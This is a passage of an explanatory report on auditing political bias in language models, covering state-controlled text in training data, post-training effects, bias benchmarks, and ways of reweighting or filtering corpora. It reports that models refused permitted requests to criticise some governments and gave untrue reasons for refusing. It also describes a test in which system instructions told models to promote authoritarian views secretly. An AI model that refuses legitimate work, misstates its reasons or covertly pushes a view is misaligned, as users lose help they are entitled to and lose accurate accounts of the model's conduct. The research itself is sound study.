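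The sixth study covers 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, which is true of Vietnamese but not of Spanish. The country's media therefore probably supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers about its leaders and institutions were in its own language compared with English. To check whether answers in some languages are simply more favourable to governments in general, the researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China.

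The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models it tested, the researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They therefore repeated several of the tests on models from 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on their website, covers nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also reappeared.

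In the new tests, the researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which they had kept in the original tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the China audit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of those about the 37 countries. If these were the most sensitive questions, the gap measured on the rest could be misleading.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time. That figure understates the slant, because the English answers were already so favourable that the Chinese ones could hardly be more so.

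*Memorization Evidence* covers ten newer models and reports that newer and larger models memorised phrases at higher rates. But the researchers let these models answer with up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and told them to continue the text without comment. Both changes make a match more likely, so it's safer to compare state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model than to compare new models with old ones.

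### Objections and replies

Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last, with nothing else mixed in, and text that comes late in training tends to have more influence. In CulturaX, by contrast, state-coordinated text is scattered through a corpus that is more than 98% other material. Waight and colleagues raise this problem and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not a copy of commercial training.

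Tice and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pre-training achieved most of the benefit of adding them throughout. The same amount of scripted news would therefore probably have had less effect if Llama 2 had been trained on it earlier. But commercial models may be trained on much more of it. CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents, about 48 times the number of examples in the experiment, though many may contain only a copied section.

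The language gap may have other causes. People who sincerely support the Chinese government write in Chinese, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese than in English. Ordinary web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable, so scripted news can't be the whole explanation. The comparison across 37 countries is some evidence against such alternatives, because it would be odd for unrelated causes to follow press freedom so closely. But countries with little press freedom may also have less text online and fewer people rating chatbots' answers in their languages.

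Waight and colleagues reply that no single study is decisive and each could have an innocent explanation, but that the influence of state media control best explains all six together. This is reasonable. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, and the audits make it likely that this has happened in commercial models. None of the studies shows how much of the gap scripted news explains.

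A harder problem is that the experiment included no comparison with uncensored text. Even its web pages came largely from an internet that the Chinese government controls, so the researchers were comparing text under more state influence with text under less. They acknowledge that they captured only some of the government's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects.

### How much post-training changes

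*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It compares seven open models before and after post-training, using invented disputes between countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Swapping the countries' roles and order helps cancel any tendency to favour the defender or the country named first.

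Bladon and Bent report preferences in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which isn't clearly different from 0. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. They describe the model's pre-training text as mainly Chinese, so this is good evidence that post-training can create a strong national preference that that text alone did not produce on this test.

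The evidence is weaker for their general claim that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, but if each direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also concede that pre-trained models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. A model's answers about who was right to shoot down an aircraft may be only weakly related to its answers about whether China is an autocracy.

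Their figures even give some support to Waight and colleagues. Before post-training, all seven models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32 in log-odds. If language made no difference, all seven would differ in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. Two of the models are doubtful cases, because one seldom gave a usable answer and the other may already have been trained on instructions. The other five also favoured China more in Chinese, but by an average of only 0.17, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Post-training didn't measurably widen the language gap on average, though it did in some models.

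Other studies also disagree about how much bias comes from pre-training and how much from later training. *MillStone* (2025) summarises two earlier findings: Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on politically biased corpora shifts a model's outputs, while Rozado found in 2024 that pre-trained models were relatively unbiased and fine-tuned ones leaned left. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between different pre-trained models. The models mostly kept their original cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning). *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a bias rate of 17.8% in one open model after pre-training. Training on sample answers roughly doubled that rate, and later stages raised it further.

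These findings can all be true if post-training strongly changes the model's answers on subjects that its examples cover and leaves answers on other subjects closer to what the model learned from the corpus. The language of the examples may matter too. When Waight and colleagues translated their instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect.

An auditor can separate the two influences by combining two corpora with two sets of post-training examples. The percentages in this invented result are the shares of answers that favour police cameras:

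| | Post-training set X | Post-training set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus with 70% support | 66% | 52% |
| Corpus with 40% support | 54% | 50% |

Changing the corpus moves the answers by 12 points under set X but only 2 under set Y. The effect of the corpus depends on what the developer does next, so the auditor should report both figures rather than their average.

### Tracing an answer to documents

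Training-data attribution traces a model's answer back to the documents that made it more likely. In principle, a document's influence is the log-probability of the answer from a model trained on all the data, minus its log-probability from a model trained without that document. If the probabilities are 0.020 and 0.019, the influence is ln(0.020/0.019), or about 0.05.

Measuring a document's influence exactly would require training a new model without it, and doing so for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the influence instead. The classic estimates, called influence functions, take too much computation for large models, according to *Assert, don't describe* (2026). *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that takes less. It adjusts one copy of a trained model towards an answer and another copy away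 from it, then compares how well the two copies predict the training text. Suppose the prediction error for an editorial is 1.9 in the first copy and 2.3 in the second, while the error for a football report is 2.1 in both. The editorial is then more likely to have influenced the answer. In the paper's tests, the method agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch.

Less opinionated documents may influence a model more than opinionated ones. *Assert, don't describe* cites research on Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, in which concrete statements about companies' commitments had more total influence on models than scorecards that rated the companies. Descriptions of how a camera network operates might also influence models more than editorials about it, but someone would have to test that.

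The influence of scripted news is hard to measure one document at a time. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of an editorial, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 999 remain, even if the copies together determined the model's answer. The auditor should therefore group near-copies and estimate the influence of the whole group.

Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should name two methods in advance, then retrain a small model without the documents those methods identify to see whether the answer changes.

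### What a small experiment would cost

If a developer has released versions of a model from before and after post-training, an auditor can compare them without training anything. Bladon and Bent ran all fourteen of their comparisons on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. But this method isolates only the effect of post-training, so an auditor who wants to test the effect of the corpus has to change the text.

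The Llama 2 experiment is a practical model for this, because each copy fits on one A100, an older training chip. The researchers used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original parameters alone. An auditor of the camera corpus could do the following:

1. Choose an open model that has probably seen little of the text in question.
2. Prepare three equal samples: the corpus as it is, the corpus after a proposed change, and unrelated text in the same language.
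3. Train three copies on each sample, with the documents in different random orders, to see how much the results vary when the text stays the same.
4. Give all nine copies the same post-training.
5. Ask them 150 questions about cameras and some about other subjects, and have people compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

The training is cheap. Each copy is trained on 64,000 examples of 512 tokens, or about 33 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 13 billion × 33 million, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about seven hours. If post-training and questions bring the total to ten hours per copy, nine copies take 90 hours and cost $180 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

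Paying people to rate the answers costs more. In each of three pairs of model copies, one copy is trained on the original corpus and the other on the changed corpus. Asking every copy the same 150 camera questions produces 450 pairs of answers. If three raters each spend two minutes on every pair, they need 45 hours in total, which costs $1,125 at $25 an hour. A language model could do most of the rating for less, if people check a sample.

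An experiment this small can miss real effects. With 150 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points. Waight and colleagues added only scripted news to one copy and none to another, but an auditor might test a smaller change, such as cutting the share of pro-camera documents from 67% to 50%. That could easily shift the answers by less than 8 points. With 600 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. If the auditor still finds no difference, any effect in this set-up was probably smaller than about 4 points.

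A builder with more money could follow Tice and colleagues and change only the last stage of pre-training, where the new text is mixed with ordinary text. That stage used 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens, so it should take roughly 1,800 of the 20,000 H100 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $5,400 per run instead of $60,000. Three runs on each of two mixes would cost about $32,000. The model would still be trained on the changed text last, so the builder might overestimate the text's effect.

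## Testing a finished model when its training text is secret

Only someone who has a training corpus can test it by changing it. The developers of the leading commercial chatbots keep their corpora secret, so an outside auditor has to work from what the developers publish about them and from the models' answers.

### What developers have to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they also used licensed data, their customers' data or text from other models. They give the amount of text in broad ranges, such as one billion to ten trillion tokens. If they crawled the web themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or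 fewer if the company is small. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

The summary gives an auditor a few leads, such as whether Baidu Baike is on the list and which newspapers are missing. But it doesn't show what is in the documents. Two developers could list the same discussion forum even if one kept 900 posts supporting police cameras and 100 opposing them, and the other kept 100 supporting them and 900 opposing them.

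Domain names don't reliably identify even government text, since most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites. The template also doesn't include samples of the text or a record of what the quality filters removed, so it doesn't help detect most omissions.

### Why one question is not enough

An auditor can question the model instead, but the answer may depend on the form of the request. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 political proposals before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a tweet, and worded each request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

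One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. In response to the 77 neutrally worded requests, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused 3 times. On a scale from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favour), the 74 texts average −0.46. An auditor who sent only one of these requests could have reported almost any position.

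Multiple-choice questionnaires are more dependable in one sense. Einwiller and colleagues built AuAu, a test of authoritarian tendencies, and gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires that social scientists developed for people. One statement is that the country needs law and order instead of more civil rights. When the researchers reversed the order of the possible answers, the models' scores hardly changed relative to one another (a correlation of 0.93).

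But the scores didn't predict what the models wrote in response to more ordinary requests. Einwiller and colleagues also had the models respond to the statements in their own words, choose what to do in 120 short scenarios, and write 1,000 texts on political subjects, based on requests from real users. The authoritarian content of these texts had a correlation of 0.01 with the multiple-choice scores, 0.65 with the responses in the models' own words, and 0.56 with the scenario choices. These figures come from only 14 models, so all three are uncertain, and the true value of the first could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.61. Still, an auditor with time for only one short test should let the models answer in their own words.

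Some questions in *World Values Survey*-style questionnaires make no sense for a model because they ask about people's own lives rather than their opinions. In an example from *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a model had to say how often the police or military interfere with people's private lives in a neighbourhood, and it chose "not at all". The model has no neighbourhood, but a careless auditor could record this answer as trust in the police.

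### Balance between parties

The developers' own tests mostly concern the two sides of American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 subjects, worded from different political positions and with different degrees of emotion. A grading model looks for five faults:

- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
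- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The second figure understates how often political answers are biased, because it also counts answers about things like recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 is about politics, 0.01% of all answers is 1% of the political ones.

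Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and its partner for the same essay about the Republicans' approach. A grading model then checks whether the two responses are equally helpful. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader.

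Models used as graders may misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models to grade responses to role-played political dilemmas from −100 (right) to +100 (left). As a check, the graders also scored an answer written to be balanced, and they gave it 15.5. Seven of the eight models tested scored between 25 and 39. Claude's score of 25 falls to about 9 if 15.5 is treated as the centre, but a single balanced answer is weak evidence for moving the centre.

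Asking people avoids this problem. Khetan and Khetan cite a study by Westwood and colleagues at Dartmouth and Stanford, which used responses from more than 10,000 Americans and found a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) instead compares models' predicted votes with the recorded votes of real parties on the same matters. The predicted votes were left-leaning or centrist.

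In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that six models showed no clear preference for any party. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers used a model to classify the texts and had not finished checking its labels by hand.

Their measure of closeness is the average distance between a model's position and a party's, and the parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never a neutral 0. A model that is neutral on everything will therefore be closest to whichever party most often answers "agree" or "disagree" rather than "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever that party's policies are. This matters for GPT, which wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

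### Balanced between parties, one-sided on elections

A larger problem is that a model can be perfectly balanced between parties and still favour one kind of government. In this invented test, two parties and two models have positions from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree):

| Statement | Party A | Party B | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income tax | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
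| Admit more refugees | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Put police cameras in every town square | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Let the president postpone elections in a crisis | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

Model M's average distance from each party is (2 + 2 + 1 + 4)/4, or 2.25, and Model N's is (2 + 2 + 3 + 0)/4, or 1.75. Both models pass a test of balance between the parties, though M's answers would let a president postpone elections and N's would not. Without the last two statements in the questionnaire, the models' results would be identical.

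Real questionnaires do leave out statements on which every party agrees. Bruinsma and colleagues took most of their proposals from three websites that match Swedish voters with parties, and such statements are of little use for that matching. One of the eight policy areas is "Rights, Democracy, and Culture", but no proposal in the study is about police cameras, the interception of messages or how Sweden should choose its government. This omission was reasonable for a study of an election campaign, but it means that the finding of no clear party preference is not evidence about regime type or surveillance.

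### Tests for democracy and authoritarian rule

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) point out that left–right tests in general take a democratic system for granted. They tested whether eight language models favor democratic or authoritarian rule, using a questionnaire, ratings of leaders and a question about role models.

The questionnaire was the F-scale, which psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. The models rated their agreement with each of its 30 statements from 1 to 6. In English, most models averaged below the midpoint of 3.5. Einwiller and colleagues object that researchers have largely replaced the F-scale with better measures. Some of its statements also have little to do with who should govern. For example, someone can agree that young people need strict discipline and still want competitive elections.

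The second part is closer to politics. Piedrahita and colleagues took 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and asked each one about the leaders of 197 countries. They rescaled each answer x from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of −1 to +1, using (x − 2.5)/1.5, and averaged the results for each leader. They used V-Dem's classification of governments to determine which leaders counted as democratic.

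In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones, by 0.14 to 0.24, which is only about 0.2 to 0.35 points on the original four-point scale. The gap was 0.18 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.19 for Qwen3, both Chinese, and 0.15 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Mandarin, the models rated authoritarian leaders 0.17 higher on average than in English, but they also rated democratic leaders 0.10 higher, so more than half of the rise for authoritarian leaders was shared by democratic ones.

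The English gap is a slant if the standard is neutrality between democracy and autocracy, which would mean no gap at all. An auditor who instead wants due weight for evidence would expect a gap wherever the evidence shows that authoritarian leaders govern worse. That auditor would need results for each question, not just an average over all 39, because some autocrats may deserve high marks on questions such as whether a leader "can get things done".

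For the third part of *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs*, Jin, Strauss and colleagues (2025) asked language models to name a role model from each of 222 nationalities, a question that doesn't mention politics. They report that up to half of the political figures named were authoritarian, including the dictators Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania.

Those two names are hard to defend as role models, but the rate of one half is harder to interpret. If eight of a country's ten best-known political figures ruled without competitive elections, a model that picked among them at random would name an authoritarian 80% of the time. An auditor would need to know that share for each country before calling the result a bias. The rate also depends on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the figures as authoritarian or not. Two people checked 100 of its classifications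 and found them plausible.

AuAu improves on this by including the kinds of text users request. All 17 models' questionnaire answers often agreed with authoritarian statements, but only about 1% to 8% of their texts expressed authoritarian attitudes. The models with the highest rates included Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from the European Union and GigaChat from Russia, so country of origin was not a useful guide. The texts expressed acceptance of authority more often than support for harming people or attachment to tradition.

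The scoring rule is not neutral, though. A text counts as authoritarian if it expresses one of these attitudes without enough criticism, and the ideal score is zero. A user who asks for the best case for one-party rule, to understand its supporters, might want the kind of text that the rule penalises. Einwiller and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out requests that demanded a particular viewpoint. An auditor who wants equal space for democracy's critics should still treat AuAu as a measure of one possible fault, not of distance from neutrality.

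### Which governments models will criticise

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether a model will help a user criticise a government. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 its researchers sent ten models requests about five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

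The researchers used seven requests for each of four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and sent each request five times to each of ten models. They received 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses. They wrote in English from an address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
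|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Text that justifies or satirises violence | 94% | 92% |

The first row covers up to 2,000 requests on each side, so random variation between answers can't explain the gap. The choice of places could matter more, because there were only ten. Four of the five restrictive places had the four highest refusal rates, Taiwan had the fifth highest, and the remaining restrictive place had the sixth. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten places into two groups of five would rank the restrictive group that high or higher, so a coincidence is unlikely.

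But Taiwan's refusal rate suggests that restrictive laws aren't the only cause of the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and poems about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the models avoid internationally sensitive subjects, which would include both Taiwan and several of the restrictive places.

The models also differed greatly from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Some of the other figures conflict. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

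The reasons models gave for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying it couldn't criticise any political leader in this way, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and cited Thai law. The Oversight Board warns against treating such explanations as evidence of why a model refused.

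When the models did give opinions, these mostly leaned against authoritarian governments. The models were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one, often citing democratic values or human rights. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, usually because of the danger. Their answers about whether a leader had done a good job did not differ significantly between permissive and restrictive governments.

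An auditor should report a model's answers about a government separately from what the model will help users write about it. If a model describes a government as repressive but refuses to write a flyer against it, its answers are not slanted in that government's favour. But the refusals still make critics' work harder, especially where the government already punishes criticism.

### The shortage of surveillance tests

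Few tests deal with surveillance, and those that do tend to measure something else. Khetan and Khetan include a question about public safety cameras and neighbourhood surveillance, but combine the answers with those on other subjects into a left–right score. Deference to authority counts as conservative in that score, so the score has the same weakness as left–right labels for a corpus.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) examines whether a chatbot will help someone carry out surveillance. This is important for safety, but it is a separate question from what attitudes the chatbot expresses, because a model could argue strongly against phone tapping in an essay and then help a user plan it.

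The item in the Swedish study closest to surveillance is a proposal to make health and education staff report undocumented migrants to the authorities. Grok's average position was +1.22, compared with −0.03 for the other five models. This difference could reflect positions on migration as easily as positions on surveillance, and one item isn't enough to tell which.

An auditor could build a better test by borrowing the Swedish method. The auditor would combine two kinds of surveillance (street cameras and reading private messages), three kinds of control (by a court, by the ministry itself and by nobody) and four countries into 24 cases, then pair each case with 25 writing tasks, for a total of 600 requests per model. People can then label a sample of the texts with the same coding scheme as for a corpus.

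Suppose 60% of a model's texts support surveillance cameras when a court has to approve them, and 20% do when nobody has to. The support depends on legal control, as it does for many people. If the figure is 60% in both cases, the model's texts don't reflect a difference that matters to people on both sides of the dispute.

Comparing countries is harder. If support under court control is 60% for Britain and 30% for China, the model may be biased against China, or its answers may reflect doubt that a Chinese court would ever refuse the police. The auditor can test this by adding the same fact to both requests, for example that the court rejected a third of applications last year. If the gap closes, that doubt probably explains it, but if the gap stays at 30 points, the country's name has its own effect.

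### From the answers back to the corpus

Even a clear result from such a test wouldn't show that the corpus was slanted. A model's answers also depend on post-training, the instructions a company gives it, any web pages it has just retrieved and any stored information about the user.

Post-training is the hardest of these for an outsider to remove. Einwiller and colleagues could examine its effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The pre-trained version wrote authoritarian texts about as rarely as other companies' finished models did. After post-training, the model wrote them somewhat less often but agreed with more authoritarian statements in the multiple-choice questionnaires. Someone with only the finished model's questionnaire score could have blamed the corpus for agreement that post-training had increased.

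System instructions are text that a company places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. Einwiller and colleagues wrote instructions telling models to promote authoritarian views secretly, and all 17 models except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 became more authoritarian. An auditor who uses a model through its programming interface can choose the instructions, as the Oversight Board did, and switch off web search. This gives a cleaner test of the model, but fewer people use it in that form.

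For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the product people actually use, recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five American states in the last days before the November 2026 elections. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Answers differ a little even under the same setting, and asking twice let the researchers measure this variation and subtract it from the effect of memory.

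With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, memory changed an answer's slant by about 0.1 points more than ordinary variation did. Both effects are small, and the results are preliminary. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The Swedish study had no such histories, but the researchers want to examine their effect next, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

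If a model with web search off gives correct, specific details of a little-known protest, its training data almost certainly included some text about that protest. A model that gives no details may still have been trained on such text, because post-training can teach it to avoid the subject. Memorisation probes have the same limitation.

The refusals to criticise certain governments could have several causes. People in Thailand, for example, risk prison for insulting the king, so the training text may contain little criticism of him for a model to imitate. It may also contain many warnings about the law. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid anything that could endanger a user, or the developer may have deliberately restricted such criticism. The Oversight Board could not tell which cause was responsible.

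An output test is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask the developer. If 60% of a model's texts support uncontrolled phone tapping, an auditor has good reason to request the pre-trained version or a random sample of the training documents about phone tapping.

### The American rule on neutrality

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

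The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain documents from sellers, including a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. They can also ask how the seller tested for bias and what it did during pre-training and post-training. But the guidance doesn't require anyone to examine the training text or set a limit on how far the answers may lean politically.

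The word "intentionally" excludes much of what this kind of audit is meant to find. A developer who chose Baidu Baike for its size, and so passed on the Chinese government's view of democracy, would not have encoded that view intentionally. The order also doesn't define neutrality by any of the standards an auditor could apply. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a choice many Americans would regard as partisan. Model M, whose answers are equally far from both parties and would let a president postpone elections, could probably meet a requirement to be nonpartisan.

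A proposed policy statement on which the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 has a similar gap. According to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, it concerns companies that secretly train models to distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert considers this threat speculative but sees a real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board found. A rule in those terms would probably not cover a refusal to write a protest flyer, however, because a request for one isn't a factual question.

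## Changing a corpus to fit a standard

A builder who disagrees with the mix an audit finds can change the corpus by adding text, weighting some documents more heavily than others, removing political text, removing or labeling government-scripted text, or having a model rewrite documents. Any of these can improve a measured score, but each also changes the corpus in ways the builder didn't intend.

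### Adding missing text

The obvious way to fix an omission is to add text, which deletes nothing, but the builder has to look for the particular events and arguments that the omission tests found missing. A bigger crawl mostly brings in more of what the corpus already has. Yang notes that eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, where the government shapes what people publish online. If 80% of a Russian-language corpus comes from websites there, doubling the corpus by collecting text in the same way will leave that share at about 80%. Yang therefore doubts that more data can solve the problem without other changes.

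In the camera corpus, those are complaints from people the police have watched. A builder might manage to interview 75 of them. A language model could quickly write thousands of such complaints, and the experiment with stories about AI systems showed that invented documents can change a model a great deal. But a model writing as someone the police followed for a year can draw only on what people have published, and these accounts are missing because nobody published them.

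Yang also notes that a government needs examples of forbidden text to detect it automatically, and that a government with few examples at home can collect them from countries without censorship. A public corpus that restored everything Chinese censors delete would therefore also be good training data for automated censorship.

### Counting some documents more often

If the builder wants 150 documents from people who were watched but has only 75 interviews, they can train the model on each interview twice. This is reweighting, and it takes little work because it needs no new text.

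Ceron and colleagues had a model label a random sample of documents from the Dolma corpus, and it labeled 4.2% as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning. To meet an equal-space standard, the corpus builder could count each right-leaning document 2.8 times (4.2/1.5), so that each side makes up about 4.1% of the reweighted corpus. The builder could instead count each left-leaning document 0.36 times, which leaves each side with about 1.5%. Both methods meet the standard, but the first produces a corpus with more than twice as much political text.

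The change also alters where the text comes from. Counting only Dolma's 25 largest sources, blogs supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones. Highly ranked news outlets supplied 7% and 11%. In 100,000 documents, that works out as follows:

| Source | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right-leaning, counted 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 504 | 255 | 714 |
| News outlets | 462 | 105 | 294 |

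Before the change, there are 1.3 political blog posts for every political news article from these sources, and afterwards there are 1.6. The effect is larger in Dolmino, the smaller corpus used towards the end of OLMo 2's pre-training, where news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and only 1% of the right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, parity raises the number of blog posts per news article from about 1 to 1.9.

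A builder could weight blogs and news separately. In Dolma, this would mean counting right-leaning blog posts about twice and right-leaning news articles 4.4 times. In Dolmino, each right-leaning news article would have to count roughly 44 times. A model trained on the same few articles 44 times may well learn to reproduce them word for word.

The subject matter of the added documents also matters. Dolmino's right-leaning text comes almost entirely from blogs, and its other sources include the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, both of which Ceron and colleagues describe as fundamentalist Christian. Someone who added more of this text to include arguments for lower taxes would also be adding creationism. One of the larger topics across the corpora was the restoration of East Asian empires, on which the right-leaning documents contained revisionist and authoritarian narratives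 and the left-leaning ones emphasised historical atrocities. Reweighting to balance left and right could therefore unintentionally strengthen the case for authoritarian rule.

The multiplier is also only as accurate as the labels. Newer classifiers found 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Dolma's successor. If that were the true ratio in Dolma, counting each right-leaning document 2.8 times would give about 1.6 right-leaning documents for each left-leaning one, and the corpus would lean right.

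### Removing political text

Removing every document labelled left or right would cut Dolma by about 5.7%. Ceron and colleagues suggest that filtering out heavily politicised text could reduce political bias, though they don't test it. They cite research in which removing documents about biological threats reduced what a model knew about those threats. Filtering political text could similarly reduce what a model knows about politics. Reducing knowledge is the goal with biological weapons, but most people who use a chatbot to understand an election want it to know about politics.

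The 5.7% includes articles from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the *National Review* and the *Spectator*. The remaining 94.3% is mostly about other things, but it is large enough that it could still hold a lot of political information. If one in 20 of those documents were a neutral report about politics, they would make up 4.7% of the original corpus, nearly as much as the filter removed. A model trained on what is left might therefore be able to report who won an election and which laws passed, but it would be much less able to explain why people wanted those laws or what their opponents feared.

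The filter would also miss some slanted documents. On news articles, the classifier labeled 32% of the left-leaning documents and 28% of the right-leaning ones as neutral. If Dolma really contained 4.2% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning documents, and the classifier had the same error rates there, about 1.3% and 0.4% would get through. The ratio of left to right would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and the slanted documents that remained would probably be the ones whose slant is hardest to notice.

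### What China requires builders to remove

China's rules also require builders to remove political text, but mostly from one side. The first detailed version was TC260-003, a technical document from 2024. AGORA's translation of it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines a pass rate as the percentage of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks. A national standard based on TC260-003, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

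The standard applies several tests to training text:

- Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. A second check follows after collection.
- The developer then filters all the text with keywords, classifiers or human readers.
- To assess the result, people read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.
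- Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The last two tests come from an appendix of reference methods, which also describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that developers update every week.

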